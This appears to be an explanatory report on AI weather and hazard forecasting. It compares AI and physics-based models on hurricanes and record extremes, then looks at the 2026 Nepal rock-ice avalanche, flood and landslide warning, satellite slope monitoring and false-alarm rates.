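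ECMWF has run its own AI model, AIFS, every day since February 2025 and an AI ensemble since July 2025, both alongside the physics-based IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI errors are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of IFS several days ahead. For rain, the improvement is about 10 percent, equal to between half a day and a day of extra lead time. IFS is improving too, and its November 2024 upgrade brought the largest gain since 2011 in ensemble scores for conditions above the ground.

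ECMWF introduced the second version of AIFS in May 2026. It also forecasts ocean waves, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave height errors are around 10 percent smaller than those of the latest IFS.

Daily use of AIFS has exposed a weakness that tests on past weather can easily miss. Some time after its launch, the model began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". ECMWF's engineers had changed IFS, which altered the soil moisture values AIFS starts from. Rain and wet soil occur together in the training data because rain wets the soil, but the network had partly learned the relationship backwards and forecast rain because the soil was wet. The engineers corrected the soil data and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture.

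ECMWF still found a related problem when it tested the first version of AIFS with starting data from the new 2026 version of IFS. The model's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 percent. Clare and colleagues removed most of this increase in version 2 by training it on some of the new data, although a small loss of accuracy remains in the Arctic. A warning service that uses an AI model would need to repeat its tests whenever the system that supplies the starting data changes, even if the AI model itself has not.

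### Where a hurricane goes and how strong it gets

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes the most useful official test. After each season, its staff reconstruct the path and strength of every storm and compare the forecasts with these reconstructions. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in live forecasting. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic, converted from nautical miles and knots. Every row in a column covers the same set of forecasts.

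| Forecast | Position, 1 day ahead | Position, 3 days | Position, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 41 km/h |
| NHC's official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 38 km/h |
| HAFS-A, a US hurricane model | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
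| ECMWF's physics-based model | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 27 km/h | 55 km/h | 65 km/h |
| GFS, the US global model | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 24 km/h | 48 km/h | 60 km/h |

Google's model was about as accurate three days ahead as ECMWF's physics-based model was two days ahead, with errors of 123 and 121 kilometres. The extra day is very useful to anyone organising an evacuation. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* includes an abstract in which Google's researchers report a similar average gain, of a day or more, for storms from 2023 to 2025. In the Atlantic, Google's model no longer had an advantage by day five, but there were only 59 forecasts for that day, many of them for the same few storms.

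NHC's forecasters could look at Google's output before issuing the official forecast, so the two weren't necessarily independent. During Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, the official forecast made four days before landfall was off by 20 kilometres. Over the life of the storm, Google's model did as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and NOAA reports that it considerably outperformed the other individual models.

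The eastern Pacific results are more mixed. Google's model had the smallest position errors from two to five days ahead, with an error of 162 kilometres at five days against 207 for the official forecast. But HAFS-A, a detailed physics-based model, forecast storm strength best at four and five days. Its wind error at five days was 22 kilometres per hour, against 26 for the official forecast and 31 for Google's model.

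In preliminary figures for 2026 through 6 September, Google's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30 percent at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). It roughly matched the official forecast on storm strength, but a method that combines several models and corrects their usual errors did better than either. The National Hurricane Center hasn't yet published its verification of the 2026 forecasts, and its 2025 report appeared at the end of March.

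A model that is accurate on average can still be hard to use if its forecasts change sharply from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, Google's model had the smallest track errors, but its successive forecasts varied widely before settling on a more easterly path. The official NHC forecast shifted steadily, and former NHC branch chief James Franklin, quoted by Local 10, thought it had converged on the track sooner. However, ECMWF's advisory committee considered AIFS generally less jumpy than IFS, so the problem may be specific to particular models or storms.

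### The missing wind, and a repair

AIFS forecast storms in the right place but made them much too weak, a typical fault of AI models. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIFS's forecast wind speeds were too low by an average of 54 kilometres per hour in tests on storms from 2025. An error of that size would make a Category 3 hurricane with winds of 200 kilometres per hour appear in the forecast as a Category 1.

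AI models forecast hurricanes as too weak partly because their grid is too coarse for the storm's core, and partly because training for the smallest average error blurs the forecast. ECMWF found in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* that the usual final stage, training on sequences of several steps, improved tracks but made storms far too weak. When its researchers left out the sequences, the model kept most of the improvement in tracks and matched IFS on strength, so part of the weakness came from a training choice that developers can change.

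Google avoided much of the problem by training its model on a historical database of cyclones as well as on gridded weather data. The database records each storm's estimated peak wind, so training could penalise the model for forecasting winds that were too weak, even where the gridded data also understated them.

Maier-Gerber and colleagues left AIFS unchanged and trained a second system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's errors. It uses the forecast track and strength of the storm, along with the surrounding wind, temperature and humidity. On the 2025 storms, which were not in its training data, it cut the average shortfall in forecast wind speed from 54 to about 4 kilometres per hour. The typical error in either direction fell to around 20 kilometres per hour, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model.

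Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 56 kilometres per hour within a day, was the hardest test. It can leave people on the coast with very little time to prepare. The correction reduced the error in such cases from around 130 to 43 kilometres per hour. All the systems still underestimate some of the peaks, and in August the correction was a prototype for single forecasts, not yet a live service. WeatherNext 3's ensemble has too narrow a spread for storm strength and size, more so than WeatherNext 2's, so a forecaster who took it literally would be too confident.

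Winter storms matter more than hurricanes in Switzerland. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, tracked more than 1,000 storms from the winter of 2023–24 in the forecasts of seven AI models. The models predicted the storms' tracks as well as IFS did for up to ten days, but their forecasts of storm strength were persistently biased. Repeating this test with the 2026 models would be useful, because the fixes for hurricanes relied on a special database and won't automatically carry over to winter storms.

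### Record heat, cold and wind

A very strong hurricane can still resemble earlier ones. Record-breaking weather is a harder test for AI models because the location where it occurs has not seen such weather before.

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the first global test of this kind, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land square outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any higher temperature in the same month of 2018 or 2020 as a heat record, and defined cold and wind records in the same way. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but these are not separate events, since one heatwave can cover thousands of squares and last for days.

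Record-breaking weather is so rare that errors in forecasting it barely change a model's average score. Heat records made up 0.09 percent of the roughly 179 million combinations of place and time in the 2020 test. Suppose a model has an average squared error of 4 overall and 10 on heat records. If its squared error on those records doubled, its overall error would rise by only about 0.2 percent.

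Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all days combined, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models also predicted too few records. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated how extreme it was, almost in proportion, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in their training data.

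A test on record days alone would favour a model that always predicts records, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one followed. HRES was still more accurate, and it also correctly forecast more of the actual records for a given share of false alarms.

Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that Erich Fischer of ETH Zurich called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. However, the three AI models date from 2022 and 2023, and each gives a single forecast. Could blurring explain the whole result?

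Suppose the old record is 39 degrees, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40. A blurred forecast gives the average, 38. If the temperature reaches 40, that forecast misses the record, with a squared error of 4. A single physics-based run with the same information would give 36 half of the time and 40 the other half, so its squared error would average 8. Blurring explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but not why their errors on record days were larger than those of HRES. Those larger errors probably did reflect a real problem with unfamiliar weather in the older models.

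Two papers from October 2026 evaluate AI ensembles instead and report better results. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land. The AI ensembles did better in all regions and at all lead times considered, including for record-breaking heat, even after the researchers statistically corrected the ECMWF ensemble. The AI ensembles also missed fewer records, and weather station measurements confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for most of the variables and lead times it covers.

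Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to struggle too, because developers train them on the same historical data, but they seem to have been wrong about heat. A weather service choosing a system today would compare ensembles, so the October results are the better guide. But those results only compare systems with each other, and an AI ensemble can beat ECMWF's and still put too low a probability on the very largest records. There is also less evidence for cold and wind than for heat.

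### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Training doesn't determine what a network will do beyond the examples it learned from. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with several networks that fit the same curve almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but go in arbitrary directions outside that range.

A physics-based model has no such boundary. The equation that calculates wind from differences in air pressure still applies when those differences are larger than any on record. These models can also go wrong in unprecedented weather, because they use approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence that scientists have tuned to past observations. But the basic equations still hold, which limits the errors.

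To test whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than those in its training data, researchers trained two versions of FourCastNet, an early AI model. One version was trained on all the ERA5 data and the other on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. The researchers then gave both versions the early stages of Category 5 storms. The two were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, but the version trained without strong storms couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms. Zhang and colleagues cite the improvement from including strong storms as a reason to add more extremes to the training data.

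In the same experiment, when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the model still had some ability to forecast Category 5 storms there, evidently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans. Similarly, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in April 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from comparable storms in wetter places.

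The strongest reason to think AI models can forecast record-breaking weather is that most records are local, so the training data may include similar weather from elsewhere. A temperature of 40°C would be extraordinary in Scotland, but the data contain thousands of examples from Spain. However, the causes may differ. In some heatwaves the soil dries out, and the sun's energy heats the air instead of evaporating water. A model that has learned this pattern from Spanish data has to recognise when it starts to happen in Scotland. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues did badly on local records even though their training data included hotter places, so they can't have transferred much of what they had learned. For a hurricane stronger than any on Earth since 1940, a model would have no comparable example from any ocean to learn from.

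Researchers could also create the missing examples. In a technique called ensemble boosting, they take a physics-based simulation of an extreme event and rerun it many times from shortly before the event, with tiny changes each time. Some of the new runs produce a more extreme event than the original, and researchers can add these to the training data. An AI model trained this way would also learn any errors in the simulation, but it would probably still learn more from somewhat unrealistic superstorms than from having no examples of them.

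Hybrid models keep the physical equations for large-scale air movement and use neural networks for processes that are hard to calculate, such as cloud formation. They should handle unfamiliar weather better than pure AI models, but they run more slowly. KIT (2026) lists them among the possible remedies, along with methods from extreme value statistics, which estimates how quickly the odds fall for events larger than any recorded so far.

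Ensembles are the remedy with the most evidence behind them. A single forecast near 38 degrees rules out a record of 39, but an ensemble centred on 38 can have members at 40 or 41. Those members can justify a warning even if the record is not certain. An ensemble must vary enough to include such members, which is why the narrow spread in WeatherNext 3's cyclone forecasts matters.

The withheld-storm experiment is worth repeating with a 2026 ensemble. The heat results suggest that newer models handle local records better, but don't show how a model would perform if its training data contained no comparable event from anywhere.

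### What a larger archive could add

A satellite archive like the one in Lugano could give a model better data on extremes that are already in the ERA5 reanalysis. ERA5 includes hurricanes from 2005, for example, but usually with winds that are too weak. Satellite images and radar measurements of the same storms show their structure in much more detail. Adding these to a network's training data could raise the maximum wind speed in that data without increasing the number of storms.

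Forecasts could also improve by using measurements that current systems leave out. Maier-Gerber and colleagues say that satellite images, the heat stored in the upper ocean and satellite readings of sea-surface wind could help their correction in the hardest cases. WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts are already an example. The rainfall dataset Google built from GPM's radar agrees better with ground radar and rain gauges than IMERG does, and the forecasts trained on it scored better when checked against US radar.

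Slow processes are harder for AI models to learn. Furner and colleagues point out that ocean temperatures and soil moisture, which influence heatwaves, change so gradually that a few decades of data may not be enough for a model to learn their behaviour. More kinds of measurement would help a model describe the current state of the soil, but would not give it more droughts to learn from.

The same limit applies to all weather records. In a stable climate, each year is equally likely to hold the record at a given place. If researchers add ten years of data to a model's existing 40, the chance that the new years include a record is only 20 percent. Warming makes new heat records more likely and new cold records less likely. But NASA's satellite data don't add any years, because ERA5 goes back to 1940 and already covers the whole satellite era.

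For events more extreme than any on record, the Alps computer in Lugano might therefore be more useful than the copied NASA data. If ETH's climate modellers used it to simulate thousands of physically plausible storms and heatwaves that never happened, an AI model could learn from them. The NASA data would help to check that the simulated storms look like real ones.

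## Can AI warn of floods, landslides and glacier collapses?

AI models can already forecast large river floods several days ahead, even on some rivers without gauges. They are much less useful for flash floods and landslides, which depend on where the heaviest rain falls to within a few kilometres. AI might identify slopes that need closer monitoring for glacier collapses, but nobody has shown that it could have predicted the Nepal disaster that AFP linked to the Swiss work.

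### What happened in Nepal

At 08:37 on 26 August 2026, a mass of rock and ice broke off the north face of Langtang Lirung, a mountain near Nepal's border with China. It came loose at about 5,120 metres, fell 2,230 metres and ran 450 metres up the opposite slope, according to CESBIO's *New clear-sky image of the Rasuwa rock-ice avalanche*. The US Geological Survey estimated in *2026 Nepal Debris Avalanche and Flash Flood* (2026) that the impact released as much energy as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake.

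Drone images discussed in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, show that the break ran through the bedrock under the glacier, though news reports usually call the event a glacier collapse. A warning system that tracks only the ice could miss a failure in the rock below.

The avalanche picked up more ice and debris and hit the Lhende, a small river. *Bhotekoshi–Trishuli Catastrophic Flood* (Chand, Kayastha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the avalanche must have blocked the river for a few minutes before the water and debris burst through, though it has no direct evidence of a dam. It estimates, based on assumed depths, that more than 142 million cubic metres of material moved. The comparable disaster at Chamoli in India in 2021 involved about 27 million.

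It is still unclear why the rock gave way that morning. Meltwater may have seeped into an existing crack, according to Nepali Times' *More clues about the Nepal-China flood* (2026). The glacier had retreated 450 metres between 1990 and 2020, which probably removed support from the slope, according to Liu, Khatri and colleagues' *RHA Report No. NP3* (2026), a rapid assessment published two days after the flood.

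On 3 December, Nepal's government declared dead 3,915 people missing since the August floods, raising the country's toll from 1,451 confirmed deaths to 5,366, according to IANS's *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August floods* (2026). China has reported 43 people killed and 519 missing on its side of the border but hasn't updated that count recently, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nepal declares thousands missing in August floods dead, clearing way for closure* (2026).

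### Were there signs beforehand?

Researchers disagree about whether AI can warn of these disasters. The most encouraging result comes from Manoochehr Shirzaei, a geophysicist at Virginia Tech, whose team analysed radar images taken by Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites between 8 January and 18 August. They found that rock and ice near the area that collapsed were moving downhill at up to about 10 millimetres a month, and speeding up. Shirzaei considers the acceleration more important than the speed, according to Gizmodo's *Satellites Watched a Himalayan Glacier Speed Up for Weeks* (2026).

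This slope was moving at only about 12 centimetres a year, while glaciers typically move 10 to 200 metres a year. A program that ranked slopes and glaciers by speed would have put it below nearly every glacier in the Himalayas.

*Could the Bhote Koshi Collapse Have Been Predicted?* (Weedman, 2026), published by the satellite-data company Geopera, used Sentinel-2's ordinary images and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the ice moved less than two metres in the hundred days before the collapse and didn't accelerate. But Weedman placed the source of the collapse at about 5,800 metres, almost 700 metres higher than CESBIO did after a clear-sky image became available in September, so the analysis may have measured the wrong piece of ice.

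Other researchers used Sentinel-2 images to compare the small glacier above the break with the main glacier beside it. The landslide specialist Petley (2026) explains in *Precursory deformation for the 26 August 2026 Nepal landslide* that their results suggest the slope may have moved measurably before it failed. Two weeks later, he compared commercial images from 12 and 25 August and found surprisingly few signs of the coming failure. In *Precursory movement for the Langtang Lirung landslide in Nepal*, Petley (2026) also doubts that early warning systems could protect people from such events.

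Liu and colleagues list further signs: the surface ice sped up just before the collapse, cracks may have spread in the surrounding rock, and the meltwater had turned brown by 24 August. Brown water could mean that rock was breaking up under the glacier, but muddy meltwater is common in the monsoon season.

As with Blatten, these people all knew which mountain to examine. Shirzaei's result would be very useful to a forecaster if only two or three of several hundred similar slopes also accelerated slightly in a warm August, but of little use if half of them did.

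### What could have helped?

A faster weather forecast would have made no difference. The summer was warm, with 44 days above freezing at the height Weedman studied, but each of the previous two summers had almost as many and the mountain did not collapse. *When a high-mountain slope failure cascades downstream* (2026) adds that gridded weather data describe areas much larger than a single slope. Even a perfect forecast for a 28-kilometre square would not have shown which rock face was about to break.

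A flood model that calculates river levels from rain would have missed the event too, because the water didn't come from a storm. A model that computes how a given volume of water runs down a valley could have estimated who was in danger and when. Chand and colleagues ran one afterwards, treating the avalanche as 121 million cubic metres of water, and got a peak flow of 23,000 cubic metres per second at the town of Syabrubesi, roughly 20 times the average flow of the Rhine at Basel. Engineers could compute such scenarios in advance, but to issue a warning, someone would still have to know that a collapse had happened.

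Seismometers around the world recorded the collapse almost immediately. But for a few hours, officials in Kathmandu and Beijing thought it was an earthquake, according to *The Langtang Collapse* (Rauniyar, 2026). Nepal's hydrology department learned of the flood by telephone at 08:56 and sent about 632,000 text messages shortly before 09:00, after the water had destroyed the border crossing.

Rauniyar proposes an automatic system that would recognise the seismic signal of a collapse and alert the public within five minutes. AI is promising for this task because landslides and earthquakes shake the ground in different patterns. The table compares the actual messages with a hypothetical alarm at 08:42, using arrival times from Liu and colleagues and from Rauniyar.

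| Place | Flood arrived | Notice from the text messages | Notice from an alarm at 08:42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border crossing | 08:44 | None | 2 minutes |
| Syabrubesi, 14 km further on | Between 08:54 and 09:00 | Almost none | 12 to 18 minutes |
| Mugling, over 130 km from the border | About 13:00 | About 4 hours | About 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Gaidakot, at the edge of the plains | 15:30 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 6 hours 50 minutes |

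A warning would have helped most in places like Syabrubesi, where people can climb out of the valley in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues think ten minutes' warning or more could have saved many people downstream of the border. Rauniyar argues that most victims died far downstream, where there were hours to warn them. That is less certain, because the district figures may partly reflect where searchers found the bodies, some of which the river had carried a long way.

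Existing river gauges were no substitute. Oman Observer's *Nepal glacier collapse was difficult to predict* (2026) reports that they were designed for the slower rises that come with monsoon floods and glacial lakes, and that the flood destroyed four of them. At Galchhi, the river rose nine metres in half an hour. A gauge that reported every ten minutes would have shown a rise of about three metres between readings.

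Ground monitoring might have given days of notice, but only if someone had chosen this slope in advance. The region's new warning system focused on glacial lakes in China. A 2020 inventory listed 47 potentially dangerous lakes in the basins of Nepal's main rivers, but it didn't include this rock face because there was no lake there.

### River floods

A large river flood is much easier to forecast than a glacier collapse. Rain falls over a wide area, soaks into the ground until the soil can hold little more, and then runs off into streams. The flood wave takes hours or days to move down the river. A good rain forecast adds a few days of warning, so people have time to act.

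Traditional river models calculate each of these stages, and hydrologists tune the models by comparing their results with readings from a gauge on the same river. Many rivers in poorer countries have no gauge. An AI model can learn from thousands of gauged rivers how rain, snow, slope and soil determine the flow, then apply what it learned to a river without a gauge.

Flood forecasting models usually use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data day by day and carries forward a set of numbers as its memory. During training, some of these numbers come to represent stored water, such as snow or soil moisture. Stored water matters because 50 millimetres of rain may flood a saturated valley but not a dry one.

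Google published the best-known global test in *Nature* in 2024. Its researchers trained an LSTM on records from 5,680 gauges and tested it on rivers they had left out. On those rivers, the model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from GloFAS, the European global flood system. The model was also about as accurate for floods that occur once in five years as GloFAS was for floods that occur every year.

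This is real progress, and five days is enough time to move livestock or fill sandbags. But GloFAS was weak on many of these rivers, so a forecast that matches it five days early isn't necessarily dependable. Five-year floods are also fairly ordinary, and a network has few hundred-year floods to learn from. The rivers left out of the training still had gauges, which were needed to test the forecasts. A river that has never had a gauge may be smaller, drier or steeper than any of those tested.

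Satellite data could help by describing such rivers better. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, condenses many kinds of satellite observation into 64 numbers for each place. In a test with 455 Australian catchments, giving a river model these numbers as a description of each basin improved its estimates at sites it had not trained on. *Earth Observation Foundation Models for Terrestrial Ecohydrology* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and similar results. A foundation model trained on the Lugano archive could also provide such descriptions.

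Yu and colleagues find good evidence that such models capture the character of a landscape, but weaker evidence for processes that satellites can't observe directly. Independent tests of how single events unfold are rare, as are tests of whether the forecasts improve decisions. They also cite a soil moisture model that performed unacceptably badly when transferred to mountains. ETH's researchers would have to solve much the same problem in the Alps. The Aurora experiments suggest this will be difficult, because runoff was by far their weakest result.

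### Flash floods

A flash flood goes through the same stages as a river flood, but can do so in less than an hour. If a thunderstorm drops 50 millimetres of rain on a steep valley of 10 square kilometres, the valley receives 500,000 cubic metres of water. If half of that reaches the stream within an hour, the flow averages about 70 cubic metres per second, in a stream that people could normally wade across. At 3 metres per second, the water reaches a village 5 kilometres away in 28 minutes.

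If a storm forms 5 kilometres further east, its rain may fall in a different valley and miss a village entirely. The sharpened Swiss rain forecasts have an effective resolution of about 4 kilometres, so they can't show a day ahead which valley will flood. They can show that some valley in the region will probably flood, which is a good reason to put rescue teams on standby but not to evacuate one village.

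Flash flood warnings usually depend on ground radar once the storm has formed. NASA's IMERG rain maps are less suitable because each cell covers roughly 100 square kilometres, ten times the area of this valley, and the quickest version takes around four hours to appear. A model could still learn from the IMERG archive which kinds of storm and terrain produce flash floods. To warn people in real time, a country needs its own radar or very fast access to someone else's satellite images. Hourly AI forecasts that use new satellite images are progress towards this, but most tests still don't cover the heaviest rain.

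### Landslides after rain

Rain usually causes landslides by filling the spaces between soil grains and pushing them apart, which weakens the soil until it slides. Predicting this for one hillside requires knowing the soil's depth, its strength and the water pressure inside it, which satellites can't measure. Large-scale models therefore estimate where landslides are likely, not which hillside will slide.

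NASA runs a model of this kind called LHASA (Landslide Hazard Assessment for Situational Awareness). The first version used a simple rule, mapping a hazard wherever the terrain was prone to landslides and satellite rain data showed that the past seven days had been unusually wet for that place.

The second version, from 2021, replaced the rule with machine learning. NASA's scientists trained a program on records of past landslides and data on rainfall, soil moisture, snow, slope and rock type, so that it learned how these factors combine. In a test on landslides from 2019 and 2020, it was twice as likely as the first version to flag the places where landslides occurred, with the same false alarm rate. The model gives a probability for each grid cell, about a kilometre across, so a road authority can choose its own threshold.

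LHASA mainly estimates the present danger. Using forecast rain instead of measured rain can extend its estimates a few days ahead, and better AI weather forecasts should then improve them almost automatically. This is probably the most direct way to turn Knutti's one-minute forecasts into landslide warnings, but it works only for landslides triggered by rain. Rain had been falling around Langtang Lirung for eight weeks, so such a model could well have marked much of Nepal's mountains as dangerous all summer.

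Many newer AI systems only find landslide scars in satellite images after a landslide has happened, but those detections provide the labelled examples that forecasting models lack.

### Watching a slope from space

Large rock slopes and hanging glaciers often creep before they fall, and the creep often speeds up in a regular way. Engineers use this to estimate the date of a collapse:

1/v = (T − t) / k

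Here v is the speed of the slope, t is today's date, T is the date of the collapse, and k is a constant for that slope. If engineers plot 1/v against time, they get a straight line that reaches zero on the day the slope collapses. Suppose a slope moves 10 centimetres a day, and 12 days later it moves 20 centimetres a day. The value of 1/v has halved, so it should reach zero in another 12 days.

Satellites can supply such measurements, but they may come too late. In this example the slope moves 40 centimetres a day six days before the collapse and 2.4 metres a day one day before, so most of the acceleration happens between two passes of a satellite that returns every 12 days. If the pass 12 days before the collapse fails, when the slope is moving 20 centimetres a day, the next one comes on the day of the collapse. Delivering and processing the data can take another day or two.

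Fast-moving slopes are also hard to measure with radar. Each cycle of NISAR's radar wave corresponds to 12 centimetres of movement, so a slope that moves more than 2 metres between passes shifts the signal by around 20 cycles, which the software can't count. The software then has to track visible features from one image to the next, which typically detects movements of about a metre. Fresh snow, melting or rockfall can make the images impossible to compare. Weedman found that NISAR's images of the ice above Langtang could not be matched this way at any interval from 12 to 24 days.

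Steep terrain makes these problems worse because radar satellites view the ground at an angle, so some mountain faces are hidden and others appear squashed together. Petley calls the north face of Langtang Lirung unforgiving for the method. Ordinary satellite images avoid this problem but need clear skies, and Weedman found only eight days with usable Sentinel-2 images between May and the collapse.

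Some collapses are far easier to detect than others. A glacier in Tibet that normally moved 0.2 metres a day had reached 26 metres a day by the summer of 2022 and 46 in its last days, according to ESA's *A glacier quietly collapsed in Tibet*. Almost any automatic system would have flagged that acceleration, but at Langtang, Shirzaei measured movement of only about a third of a millimetre a day.

An AI system tested on the Chamoli disaster missed the slope that had collapsed, even though its developer knew which slope it was. Rakshit (2026), in *Deep Learning for Satellite-Based Mountain Hazard Screening*, trained a network to label each point in Sentinel-2 images as snow, rock, soil or debris. The software then compared images from before and after the collapse to find changes, and calculated where falling material would go.

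The reason was shade. Shadows move between images and can look like changes in the ground, so Rakshit's program ignored points that were in shadow on only one of the two dates. The slope faced northeast, and 73 percent of it was in shade in the January image, so the rule that prevented false alarms also removed the only true one. The network was small and had only 63 hand-drawn areas to learn from, so a larger model might label the ground much better. But it would still have had very little light to work with, and much of the steep, frozen rock is on north-facing slopes.

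Adding radar, which doesn't need sunlight, would be the obvious improvement. A foundation model that combined radar, ordinary images, elevation and temperature might learn when each is reliable. Training such a model would be a good use of the lower-level data in Lugano, though they include little or nothing from NISAR.

### Why Blatten was different

The glacier above Blatten had worried specialists since the 1990s, as National Geographic's *Nepal’s Glaciers Will Flood Again. Can Scientists Predict the Next One?* reports. By early 2025, rockfalls were becoming more frequent. Residents noticed them, and the authorities already had experts and instruments available.

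In mid-May the mountain above the glacier began to break up and drop rock onto the ice. The authorities ordered the last residents out on 19 May. Cameras and a radar on the ground tracked the movement, which reached about 10 metres a day. On 28 May the glacier collapsed and buried most of the village. About 300 people had already left. One man died outside the evacuated area, and the damage was about 400 million dollars.

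People and ground instruments gave this warning. A radar across the valley can measure a slope every few minutes, so it can track the last days of acceleration, which a satellite would largely miss. Knutti is probably right that satellite data showed movement more than a year earlier, but the evacuation didn't depend on that data, and no one needed AI to decide which mountain to monitor.

Corporate Knights reports that no regional system in the Himalayas can continuously monitor for sudden collapses of rock and ice. Installing a radar opposite every dangerous slope is not feasible, and many of the sites are hard to reach even by helicopter. "There are thousands and thousands of glaciers in High Mountain Asia," said Jakob Steiner, one of Liu's co-authors, according to Gizmodo. He called for methods that can cover them all. Shirzaei suggests that software automatically screen satellite data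 for suspicious slopes, which specialists would then monitor with better satellites, cameras and seismic sensors.

### A hundred false alarms

Whether this would work depends heavily on false alarms. In a hypothetical region with 10,000 steep slopes, one collapses each year. An AI system that catches 95 percent of collapses and wrongly flags only 1 percent of stable slopes would still raise about 100 false alarms each time it checked the whole region.

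One percent of 9,999 stable slopes is about 100. The system therefore produces about 100 false alarms for one true one. The chance that a flagged slope will collapse that year is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

or just under 1 percent. No government could evacuate a hundred valleys a year on those odds. But the list is still useful, because specialists can look closely at 100 slopes and could never do so for 10,000.

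Suppose they now monitor the flagged slopes with ground radar or frequent high-resolution images. This second check detects 90 percent of the slopes that are about to collapse and gives false alarms for 2 percent of the others.

| Stage | Slopes that will collapse | Slopes that won't | Chance that a slope on the list collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slopes | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| After satellite screening | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
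| After closer monitoring | 0.86 | 2 | 30% |

The authorities would now face about two false alarms for each true one, and an evacuation starts to look reasonable. But the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of every hundred collapses, and they could easily have missed Langtang if it barely moved before it fell.

The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If a harmless slope creeps every summer, satellites and ground radar will both measure the movement, so the radar won't show that the alarm is false. The specialists would need other evidence, such as whether cracks are opening or the creep is speeding up.

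It also assumes one assessment per slope per year. With a satellite that returns every 12 days, the software would assess each slope about 30 times a year. A 1 percent error rate per pass would then produce about 3,000 false alarms a year instead of 100. To keep the total at 100, the rate would have to be about 0.03 percent per pass.

A large archive could help most by lowering the false alarm rate. Decades of images of stable mountains would teach a model how slopes normally behave through snow, melting and monsoon. If this cut false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year, specialists would have 10 harmless slopes to watch instead of 100, and could afford far better instruments on each.

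The archive is less useful for testing the 95 percent catch rate, because it holds so few collapses. A system that caught 19 out of 20 would score 95 percent, but with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent.

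## Do faster forecasts save lives?

A faster forecast can save lives when a danger develops within hours, or when the model takes so little compute that forecasters can run it many times and find a threat that a few runs would miss. But the model run is usually a small part of the delay between a measurement and a person leaving the house, so cutting the run to a minute often changes little. Low cost probably matters more than speed, especially for countries that can't afford a weather supercomputer.

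Knutti said that running forecasts often and with little computing power "allows us to do early warning systems to save lives," according to eNCA. Several other things have to happen before a forecast leads to a warning that saves lives.

### From a measurement to an evacuation

Data assimilation turns the latest observations into an estimate of the present weather, and a model computes the forecast from that estimate. A forecaster compares it with other forecasts and decides whether to issue a warning. Someone else, often in a different office, sends the alert to the public. People then have to receive the alert, believe it and move to safety.

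The table gives real times for these stages. The first two come from Google's account of WeatherNext 3. The tsunami and Rwandan times come from Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026), and the Peruvian time comes from *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026).

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
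| Observations arrive | Images from geostationary satellites | About an hour |
| Data assimilation | The estimate most AI models start from | Already 6 to 12 hours old when forecasters can use it |
| Model run | ECMWF's physics-based model | About 30 minutes |
| Model run | A typical AI model | About a minute |
| Decision and alert | Pacific tsunami centre, July 2025 | Within 10 minutes of the earthquake |
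| Decision and alert | Valencia floods, October 2024 | Over 12 hours from the red weather warning to the phone alert |
| People act | Debris flows from Peru's glacial lakes | 15 to 20 minutes available |
| People act | Heavy rain in Karongi, Rwanda | Up to 48 hours available |

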